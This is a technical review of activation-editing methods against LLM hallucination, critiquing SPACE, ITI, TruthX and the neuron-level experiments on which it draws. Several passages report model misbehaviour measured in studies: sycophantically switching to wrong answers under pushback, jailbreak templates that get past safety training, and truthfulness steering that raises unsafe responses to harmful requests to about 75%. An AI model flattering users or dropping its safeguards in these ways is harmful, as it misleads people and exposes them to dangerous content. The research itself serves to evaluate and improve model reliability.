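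Its joint score on TruthfulQA fell only because its answers became less informative; the truth score rose by 2 points. Multiple-choice accuracy (MC1) also fell, from 33.9% to 22.0%. But TruthfulQA questions come without a passage. If nothing is removed, both runs give the same scores and the formula changes nothing, so the result depends on which part of the prompt counted as the passage. Wang and colleagues don't specify this.

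Ordinary fine-tuning produced a similar trade-off. Training on PDTB lowered the joint TruthfulQA score by 11.5 points, and training on TruthfulQA lowered the PDTB score by 4.7. SPACE learns from both datasets, so the fairest comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on both, which the experiments don't include.

### A test with false facts in the prompt

Questions about how events are related test faithfulness only narrowly, because the model doesn't have to summarize a document or answer from a retrieved passage. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested faithfulness more directly. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat invented facts that contradict its training and asked questions that take several steps of reasoning from those facts. In one prompt, the model is told that Stan Lee created the show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the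 United States is German. It is then asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen, and the expected answer is German.

With ten worked examples in the prompt, the unedited 7B model answered 81.3% of these questions as expected. This fell to 67.5% with ITI and 32.7% with TruthX. It also fell to 66.5% with DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, so the problem isn't limited to methods that edit activations. Asking the model to write out its reasoning lowered the result with TruthX further, to 26.5%, but raised the unedited model's to 82.5%.

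TruthX improved factual accuracy much less outside TruthfulQA. It raised MC1 on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%, but on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in longer texts, it raised accuracy only from 63.8% to 65.3%. ITI lowered FActScore accuracy to 62.4%.

Bi and colleagues conclude that these methods make a model rely too heavily on what it learned in training. They found that token scores fell for the new facts and rose for the remembered facts. Their explanation is plausible, but the expected answers in their test are false in the real world, such as that the official language of the United States is German. An edit that makes a model less willing to state falsehoods should make it less willing to give these answers. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be the intended effect of the edit, although a user who asks for reasoning from invented facts would still consider it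 a failure.

TruthX's loss on PDTB looks instead like accidental damage to the model's reading comprehension, because rejecting a false claim about how two events in a text are related doesn't usually require the model to say anything false about the world. A better choice of heads or directions might avoid such damage, but it can't resolve cases where the faithful answer differs from the true one.

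### How SPACE builds its edit

SPACE starts by recording activations for correct and hallucinated answers from both TruthfulQA and PDTB. Each prompt begins with an instruction to extract the exact answer. The method divides each layer's activation into one part per attention head.

In the formulas, this activation is taken after the attention block's output has joined the residual stream. By then the model has mixed the heads' outputs together, so a slice of the vector contains contributions from every head and every earlier layer. ITI avoids this problem by recording each head's output before the mixing. SPACE's implementation may do the same, but the preprint came without code.

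The next step trains several probes for each head, separately for the two kinds of error. One training term separates correct from hallucinated answers. Another, which should make each probe detect something different, is

L = Σ sigmoid(θᵢ·θⱼ)

summed over all pairs of probes. As written, this term doesn't favour right angles. The sigmoid keeps falling as θᵢ·θⱼ becomes more negative, so the penalty is lowest when two probes point in opposite directions, and opposite probes measure the same line. A penalty on (θᵢ·θⱼ)² would be smallest at right angles.

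SPACE then ranks the heads by probe accuracy, takes the top k for factual errors and the top k for faithfulness errors, and keeps the heads on both lists. Two random lists of 48 heads from LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 would share 48 × 48 ÷ 1,024 = 2.25 heads on average. A much larger overlap would be evidence that the two kinds of error involve the same heads. Wang and colleagues present each head's average probe accuracy over the two datasets as evidence of a shared role. An average can't establish this, because a head that scores 90% on one dataset and 50% on the other has the same average as a head that scores 70% on both.

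To find the direction, SPACE clusters the factual and faithfulness activations separately with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions. Points that lie in both a factual cluster and a faithfulness cluster form the positive set P, and all others form the negative set N. The direction is the average of P minus the average of N, and a further training step refines it.

This definition has two problems. The factual clusters contain TruthfulQA examples and the faithfulness clusters contain PDTB examples, so no example belongs to both unless the clusters are treated as regions of space. The definition also doesn't depend on whether an answer was correct, so the direction could lead towards anything the two datasets have in common, including the instruction at the start of each prompt.

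Finally, SPACE adds the vectors for the selected heads in each layer:

x_next = Norm(x̃ + FFN(x̃) + α Σ s_h θ_h)

Here x̃ is the stream after attention, Norm is a rescaling step, θ_h is the direction for head h, and s_h is the spread of that head's activations along the direction. After training, the added term doesn't depend on the input, although Wang and colleagues call the edit dynamic. In their analysis of computational overhead, they describe the term as a constant vector per layer. SPACE is therefore the same type of edit as ITI but chooses heads and directions differently.

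The abstract describes SPACE as using spectral clustering and attention-head saliency, and the NeurIPS version repeats this. The method section instead describes clustering with HDBSCAN and measuring a head's importance by probe accuracy.

### What SPACE achieved

SPACE improved both scores on all six models in the preprint:

| Model | PDTB score | Joint TruthfulQA score | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
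| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 15.1 → 23.0 | 59.5 → 71.9 | 37.9 → 51.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 26.5 → 44.6 | 54.8 → 75.8 | 41.1 → 57.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 17.4 → 26.1 | 57.6 → 67.1 | 33.9 → 53.0 |
| Alpaca-2-7B | 16.3 → 18.4 | 47.2 → 54.0 | 33.4 → 35.0 |
| Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct | 11.1 → 13.2 | 62.3 → 69.6 | 38.8 → 39.3 |
| MiniCPM-1B | 16.2 → 18.6 | 35.4 → 38.4 | 24.4 → 25.5 |

The top three models are from the main comparison, and the others are from a test of whether SPACE works on different models. Gains were much smaller in that test, with PDTB scores rising by 2.1 to 2.4 points, compared with 7.9 to 18.1 in the main comparison, and MC1 rising by at most 1.6 points, compared with at least 13.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that SPACE works regardless of the model's design, but they don't explain why the gains were smaller. One possible reason is more careful tuning on the main models.

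On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the improvement on PDTB looks real, since the average of the targeted and counterfactual scores rose from 53.2% to 58.9%. On TruthfulQA, the truth score rose by only 4.3 points, and more than half of the gain in the joint score came from informativeness.

SPACE was trained on 20% of the data from the two benchmarks and tested on the rest, so these results don't show whether the edit makes summaries more faithful or helps with new kinds of factual question. The preprint also reports no instruction-following benchmark. A higher informativeness score suggests that the edited models weren't simply refusing more often, but it doesn't measure whether they follow word limits or output formats.

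In the ablations, performance fell when Wang and colleagues recorded random tokens instead of the answer tokens, dropped the two training terms for the probes, or replaced the learned directions with random ones. Reversing the edit caused the largest drop. Performance therefore depends on which direction is added to these heads.

The evidence for shared heads is weaker. SPACE performed substantially worse when it edited every head on either list instead of only the heads on both, but this variant also changes the model more because it edits more heads. Editing an equal number of heads from only one of the lists would have been a better comparison. The ablations also don't test using a plain difference between the correct and hallucinated averages, so they don't show whether the clustering helps.

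### The proof that a shared subspace exists

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the regions for factuality and faithfulness must overlap. They define F as the set of factual activations and G as the set of faithful ones, and assume that both are non-empty, closed and convex (a set is convex if it contains the whole line between any two of its points). They then add a further assumption. For any v in F, any u in G and any λ from 0 to 1, the mixture

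w = λv + (1 − λ)u

lies in both F and G.

Setting λ = 1 gives w = v, so every point in F is also in G. Setting λ = 0 gives w = u, so every point in G is also in F. The assumption therefore implies that the two sets are identical. This is much stronger than the overlap the proof is meant to establish, and it doesn't fit the paper's claim that the two regions are different enough to cause a trade-off. It also makes the rest of the argument, which derives a contradiction from the sets being separate, redundant.

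If F and G were subspaces in the usual sense, they would both contain the zero vector, so a useful result would have to show that they share at least a line. In a space with d dimensions, subspaces with a and b dimensions must share at least a + b − d dimensions, if that number is positive. It is negative for two 100-dimensional subspaces of LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so they might share only the zero vector.

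The preprint's experimental evidence for overlap comes from Llama-3.2-1B. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this model on each dataset and plotted the activations in two dimensions. The factual and faithfulness activations were separate in some layers and mixed in others, and training on factual data increased the share of layers where they were separate. Since TruthfulQA consists of short questions and PDTB uses passages of text, the separation could reflect the type of text rather than the kind of hallucination.

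An edit that helps with both problems doesn't actually need a shared subspace. Suppose truthfulness increases along a unit vector t and faithfulness along a unit vector f, and let c = t·f. Adding t + f changes each by

1 + c

which is positive unless the vectors point in exactly opposite directions. For t = (1, 0) and f = (−0.6, 0.8), adding t alone lowers faithfulness by 0.6. Adding t + f = (0.4, 0.8) raises both by 0.4. The cost is a weaker effect for an edit of the same length. Per unit of length, each property rises by √((1 + c) ÷ 2), or about 0.45 in this example, compared with 1 for an edit that targets only one of them.

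Real models are more complicated, since later layers can respond to an edit nonlinearly. But the example shows why an improvement in both average scores isn't surprising and doesn't prove that the two kinds of hallucination share a mechanism.

### When the two goals require opposite answers

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, study the case that no compromise can solve. They ask a question such as "What is the capital of France?" with and without a passage that says it is Lyon. For building the direction, they keep only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, including in four rephrasings, but answers with the false alternative after reading the passage. They find the layer where the average activations for the two prompts differ most in angle, and compute

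v = (average without the passage) − (average with it)

They then add αv to the residual stream in that layer, at the last token of the prompt. A positive α favours the remembered answer, and a negative α favours the passage. On NQ-Swap, the share of responses that contained only the remembered answer or only the passage's answer changed as follows:

| Model | Remembered answer, steered to memory | Passage's answer, steered to passage |
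|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Each column uses a different sign of α. On Gemma-2-9B, no single setting could reach both 80.9% and 65.4%, because no response counts towards both and the two percentages add up to more than 100%. Directions from random splits of the data changed the results very little.

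Much of the effect doesn't depend on a conflict. On ParaConflict, another set of contradictory passages, steering towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. Steering with a direction built from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%. The direction may therefore mainly represent whether the prompt contains a passage and, to a lesser extent, whether there is a conflict.

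Steering also reduces accuracy when no passage conflicts with the model's memory. On such questions that the unedited model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0% with the edit towards memory, and to between 85.5% and 91.7% with the edit towards the passage. The edit towards memory damaged even answers that come from memory, which suggests that it changes more than the model's choice of source.

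Lou and colleagues applied the direction to other tasks without refitting it. On RGB, which uses deliberately false documents, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the passage raised its score from 62% to 82%. This is a gain in faithfulness, but the same answers would be new errors on a benchmark for factual accuracy. Across the four models, scores rose by 1.3 to 4.3 points on IFEval and by 0.4 to 2.6 on FollowBench, another test of checkable constraints. Many of these gains are close to the reported variation of about 1 point. The unedited IFEval scores, 25% to 35%, are far below the 70.2% that Zhao and colleagues reported for the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the two set-ups clearly differ.

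Choosing heads to edit may be less reliable than using a single direction when a passage contradicts the model's memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), earlier work by Li, Chen and Tong found that heads that favour the passage and heads that favour memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. The effects of combined edits also didn't reliably add up. The heads SPACE chooses using PDTB and TruthfulQA might therefore play a different role under such a conflict.

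Huang notes that detecting or changing a model's preference between sources doesn't show which source has authority. That depends on whether the question is about the document or the world, as with the office-holder in Huang's opening example. A fixed vector such as SPACE's can't account for this difference, because it moves every activation in the same way.

One alternative is to tell the model where each passage came from. In an experiment that Huang cites, adding source labels to retrieved text raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions but lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA, so labels aren't a reliable solution either. Huang recommends testing context-aware decoding separately with correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer, and the same tests would suit SPACE.

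## Do the located components cause hallucination, or only signal it?

A probe can show that a model's activations differ between true and false answers, but not whether the rest of the model uses that difference. Suppose neurons a and b are both active whenever a model is about to make something up, but the later layers respond only to b. A probe that reads a will detect every error, yet silencing a will change nothing. If the later layers instead respond when either neuron is active, a can cause the error, but silencing a alone won't prevent it because b is still active.

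In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly. But when they steered with the mean difference between the two sets' activations, the model refused less often and invented more. Silencing the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the sets had no effect on the model's behaviour.

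Directions taken from the model's output vocabulary worked better. One such direction favors cautious openings like "Unfortunately" over confident ones like "The", and adding it cut the share of invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. With this direction rotated 15° towards one that promotes refusals, the model declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented names, and wrongly declined 1.8% of real questions. These edits make the model decline, which is easier than making it answer correctly.

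The cautious direction and the refusal direction have a cosine of 0.12 (an angle of about 83°). Galeone and colleagues treat this as a weak but real alignment because the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. However, the two word lists behind the directions share "I", "The" and "It". If the vectors of different words were unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11.

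In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters along the difference between the class averages. This corrected none of the models' wrong TriviaQA answers at any of six strengths. But they edited one layer at one token position, by at most three standard deviations, whereas ITI shifts 48 heads by 15 standard deviations at every new token. An edit that changed many answers would probably get a few right by luck, so a rate of exactly zero suggests that their edit barely changed the text.

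### Controls that separate a cause from a signal

Any edit disturbs the model, so the most basic control is to make the same edit to an equal number of random components. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the kinds of events in generated stories, steering along a random direction lowered the rate of the target event by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. At the highest strength, steering along the chosen direction raised the rate by 34 points or lowered it by 25, relative to the random direction. A single random direction may be unusual, so it is better to use many, as Galeone and colleagues did with 100.

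Editing in both directions helps rule out general damage to the model as the explanation. If silencing a set of neurons reduces errors and amplifying it increases them, damage is an unlikely cause, since it would usually make the model worse both times. This check works only if the score can both rise and fall. In one steering test in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the unedited model gave no truthful answers, so the experiment could detect only an improvement.

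Testing on new domains shows whether the components respond to errors or to something specific to the training data, such as question format. A component that passes all three tests could still be one of many that have the same effect.

### The H-Neurons experiments

*H-Neurons* is the best-known attempt to trace hallucination to individual neurons. It covers six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 10 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept only questions that a model got right all 10 times, or wrong all 10 times without declining to answer. This gave 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong examples. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not dilute the signal.

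The contribution of neuron j at a token is

c = ‖z w‖ ÷ ‖y‖

where z is the neuron's value, w is its fixed output vector and y is the total output of its feed-forward block. The researchers averaged this number over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They trained a classifier to give 1 for the answer tokens of wrong responses, and 0 for the answer tokens of correct responses and for all other tokens. This should keep it from choosing neurons that are active for any factual claim, or for ordinary grammar.

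The training minimizes

classification loss + λ Σ |θ|

where each θ is the weight of one neuron. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons". The researchers chose λ to maximize the classifier's accuracy plus the model's TriviaQA score with these neurons silenced. The procedure therefore favours neurons that the model can lose without getting worse at trivia.

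The selected neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the total, with roughly 9 selected in Llama-3.1-8B and 160 in Mistral-7B. The table compares the accuracy of classifiers that use these neurons with that of classifiers that use the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | TriviaQA: random → selected | Biomedical questions: random → selected | Invented things: random → selected |
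|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 61.7 → 78.4 | 59.4 → 75.5 | 80.9 → 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1 → 81.0 | 52.8 → 69.5 | 57.4 → 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 → 76.9 | 56.0 → 71.0 | 56.9 → 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 → 83.6 | 61.8 → 72.0 | 58.2 → 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 → 70.1 | 52.9 → 66.0 | 50.6 → 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 → 82.7 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 69.6 → 96.7 |

The selected neurons did better in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where the classifier was worse than guessing. The random neurons also did better than guessing almost everywhere, which suggests that many neurons carry some of the signal.

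To test for a causal role, the researchers multiplied the value of each selected neuron by a factor α between 0 and 3. They didn't measure how often the models then gave false answers to ordinary questions. Instead, they measured over-compliance in four ways:

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, for example about a cat's feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
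| FaithEval | A passage with invented facts | Giving the passage's answer |
| Sycophancy | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after a correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | 390 forbidden requests in templates designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful content |

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The rise wasn't always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell as α grew, perhaps because strong amplification pushes activations outside their normal range.

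Compliance moved in both directions, which is good evidence that these neurons affect it. But the researchers don't report scaling random neurons as a comparison, so part of the effect might come from disturbing the model in general. FaithEval also counts agreement with the passage as a fault, although a user who asks what is in the passage would want the answer to agree with it.

The classifiers also worked on the base models, before instruction tuning, and tuning changed these neurons' weights relatively little. The researchers conclude that the neurons arise in pre-training, and that suppressing or amplifying them is not enough on its own to control hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

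### Four later experiments

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) directly tested whether scaling hallucination-related neurons changes how often models answer wrongly. They selected neurons separately for six domains (trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and software vulnerabilities), then scaled them in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 new questions per domain. Silencing the neurons raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about 7 answers in 3,600. Scaling them by a factor of three lowered the rate by 0.0006, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect.

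In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that silencing nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA rather than raising it, from 49.6% in the unedited model to 47.2% (p < 0.001). Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop didn't depend on which neurons they chose. They report no significance test for the remaining 1.0-point difference. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%.

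MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, showed a similar pattern on biomedical questions. Accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.7% when Cavus and colleagues silenced seven neurons and to 46.7% when they doubled them, while the random control scored 50.4%. A drop in both cases looks more like mild damage than control over hallucination. They didn't test general abilities and say they can't rule out such damage.

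Cavus and colleagues also examined why the same method might select different neurons each time. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier hadn't selected. The penalty Σ|θ| is a poor basis for choosing between such neurons. If two neurons have identical activations and need a total weight of 1, the penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. With a penalty on θ², the even split has a lower penalty, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 instead of 1. When they used the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked among the top ones. Silencing a selected neuron may therefore do little because the neurons correlated with it remain active.

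*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) found even more redundancy in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes on a single layer detected wrong medical answers with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well, and selecting neurons instead of sampling them at random helped mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50.

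In the steering tests, editing selected neurons changed the models' output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for editing the selected neurons. Some of these tests had little chance of finding one because fewer than 50 of their answers were wrong before editing. The edits were also limited to a single layer.

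The most positive result comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026). They asked models to list academic papers from memory and checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for the paper). In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they selected between 30 and 224 neurons for each field, keeping only those the classifier chose in more than 12 of 20 resamples of the data. This selection rule reduces the instability that Cavus and colleagues describe.

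The next table shows the effect on each field of scaling that field's own neurons, as the percentage of references with the field correct:

| Field | No edit | Silenced | Multiplied by 4 | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

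Amplification lowered accuracy in all five fields (p = 0.031, the smallest value this test can give with five pairs). Multiplying the title neurons by 4 made title accuracy collapse, but it also cut correct authors to 0% and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which suggests that the model could hardly cite real papers at all. Chen and colleagues silenced random neurons but didn't amplify them, so there is no control for this damage.

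Silencing the located neurons improved results for titles and authors, barely changed them for DOIs, and worsened them for years and venues. Each condition used only about 100 references, so the 6.5-point gain for titles amounts to six or seven references. The advantage over silencing random neurons narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). That control is also strange, because silencing at most a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the title score by 16 points, while Vaddi and Vaddi saw almost no effect from scaling random neurons.

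### Why the results differ

These experiments edited similar kinds of neurons but measured different outcomes:

| Experiment | Outcome | Selected neurons silenced or steered | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H-Neurons* | Over-compliance | Generally lower when silenced | Not reported |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Wrong answers in six domains | +0.19 points | About 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Correct trivia answers (Gemma 3 4B) | −2.4 points | −1.4 points |
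| Vankadaru and colleagues | Change in medical answers | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct titles in citations | +6.5 points | −16.4 points |

Much of the conflict could arise because the experiments measure different outcomes. Suppose the neurons influence how willing a model is to answer, but not what it knows. Silencing them would then make the model reject more false premises, as in *H-Neurons*. It would also make the model decline some trivia questions, which would lower accuracy in Cavus and colleagues' experiment because their judge counts refusals as incorrect. It might have no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, where most tasks ask for a label or one of a few options and so leave little room to decline. Counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would test this explanation, but none of these experiments reports those counts. The explanation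 also doesn't account for why Cavus and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they amplified the neurons.

The selection methods also differed. Vaddi and Vaddi labelled single answers, so some of the answers they counted as hallucinations may have been unlucky guesses, whereas *H-Neurons* and Cavus and colleagues required 10 consistent answers. Cavus and colleagues edited at most nine neurons, while Chen and colleagues edited up to 224. Output length matters as well. A list of references has hundreds of tokens, and changing one word early on can lead the model to cite a different paper, whereas a small edit rarely changes a one-word answer.

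### How a successful edit can mislead

Even an edit that changes the output as intended doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with subspace patching. Take activations h from one prompt and h* from another, and a direction v of length 1. The patch gives h the same component along v as h*:

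h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v

If the model then behaves as it would on the second prompt, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the relevant information.

Their simplest counterexample is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

The output always equals x, and only the third unit carries that signal. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

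Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2, which combines the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch appears to succeed perfectly, although the third unit, which carries the signal, still holds 1. The disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along v uses that difference to activate the dormant second unit. Patching either of these two units alone has no effect.

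Feed-forward blocks give this illusion plenty of room, because they have many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, each block turns 3,072 neuron values into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues tested sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and the last words are "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should continue with "Mary". They used optimization to find a direction that would make the model prefer "John", once in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and once in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed:

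| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by optimization | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feed-forward block, replacing the activation along a single direction had a large effect, even though replacing the entire activation did not have the intended effect. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of the large effect, as the illusion predicts. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

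*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition can classify even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. It attributes the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the three-unit network are partly arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They consider this less plausible in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

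If the only goal is fewer hallucinations, an edit can act through a dormant direction and still succeed. But such an edit puts the model into states that it rarely or never reaches on its own, so tests of the unedited model are little help in predicting the edit's side effects. Makelov and colleagues make the related point that a small change to a layer's weights can make a model state a new fact even if that layer never stored the old one.

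Scaling single neurons avoids the disconnected directions, because each neuron normally adds something to the residual stream. But scaling a neuron can still create an effect if its output normally cancels another's. For example, if one neuron adds 1 along some direction and another always subtracts 1, their net contribution is zero, but silencing the first leaves −1.

### Detectors outside their training data

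If a detector learns to recognize something other than hallucination, the components it picks out are poor targets for editing. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in RAGTruth, a dataset that covers question answering, summarization, and turning structured data into text. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries, so a detector could do better than chance just by recognizing the task.

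ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention and feed-forward activity, had an AUC of 0.73 on the whole dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others, which reached 0.71. By task, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, which a linear probe could detect perfectly from the activations, so a detector can easily learn to respond to the format.

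The detectors performed near chance on a different dataset. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On SQuAD, ReDeEP scored 0.52 and the other three detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on the training data and testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning.

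The same check weakens the medical results. Vankadaru and colleagues' main scores appear to pool four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B was wrong on 74% and 71% of questions in two exam datasets, but on only 5% in a set of automatically generated questions. Predicting errors from the source dataset alone would give an AUC of 0.77 for this model, compared with 0.80 for the probe. For PMC-LLaMA-7B, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77, respectively. The probe has a clearer advantage on the other two models, at 0.81 against 0.72 for BioMistral-7B and 0.86 against 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the neurons selected in Meditron-7B mainly respond to the type of question, steering them would be unlikely to correct its answers.

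Neuron-based detectors also transfer poorly between very different tasks. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments, the average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. One classifier trained on software vulnerabilities had an AUC of 0.210 on moral judgements, so it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that probes for one part of a citation had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

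Transfer works better between similar tasks. Cavus and colleagues' classifier for TriviaQA reached an AUC of 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on Natural Questions. All three datasets ask for short factual answers. Vaddi and Vaddi's domains differ in format as well as subject, so format may explain part of the gap they found. The biomedical result in *H-Neurons* also fits this pattern. Good detection on several sets of short questions is therefore weak evidence that the same neurons are involved when a model summarizes a document or writes a long answer.

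## Why would an edit against hallucination weaken instruction-following?

An edit that reduces false answers could make a model worse at following instructions for at least three reasons. First, the edited component may have a function that causes errors on some prompts but is needed on others. Second, hallucination and a useful behaviour may come from separate mechanisms that overlap in the same heads or directions. Third, the edit may disturb activity that the model needs to choose any token. Most of the experiments below measure refusals or multiple-choice accuracy, so they show how an edit could damage instruction-following but not how often this happens.

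### One job, two kinds of prompt

Suppose a component makes a model accept whatever the prompt assumes. If a user asks "Why did Britain adopt the euro in 2003?", the model should correct the false premise. But if another user pastes in a chapter from an alternative-history novel in which Britain did adopt the euro, and asks which currency Londoners use according to the chapter, the model should answer "euros". An edit that suppresses the component to fix the first answer could make the model answer "pounds" to the second question, which would be a failure to follow the instruction.

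In an invented example, the margin is the model's score for going along with the user minus its score for resisting. It is 1.0 on the false premise and 1.5 on the question about the novel, and the component contributes 2.4 to each. Silencing the component lowers the margins to −1.4 and −0.9, so the model corrects the first user but also contradicts the second. Halving its output gives −0.2 and 0.3, and both responses are right. Halving works only because the question about the novel started with the larger margin. If the two margins were swapped, no edit strength would get both responses right.

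The over-compliance results in *H-Neurons* fit this explanation, but they don't show what happens to requests that a model ought to follow.

If one component does both jobs, the edit has to depend on which source the user wants the model to use. Huang therefore proposes a test with an explicit instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document, in addition to tests with correct, misleading and uninformative passages. An edit that only makes a model distrust documents would do well on the misleading passages but badly on the correct passages and the counterfactual document.

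### Heads shared with refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested whether edits for truthfulness also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. They applied ITI and TruthX to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted it with harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongReject, and used a safety classifier to judge the responses. Both edits improved accuracy on TruthfulQA but also raised the share of unsafe responses.

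They also built a simpler edit. They trained the model to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, but allowed only a rank-1 change to the feed-forward weights, which can alter a block's output only along a single direction. Steering along this direction makes the model hallucinate more, and steering against it (negative strengths) should make it more truthful:

| Strength | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
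|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no edit) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

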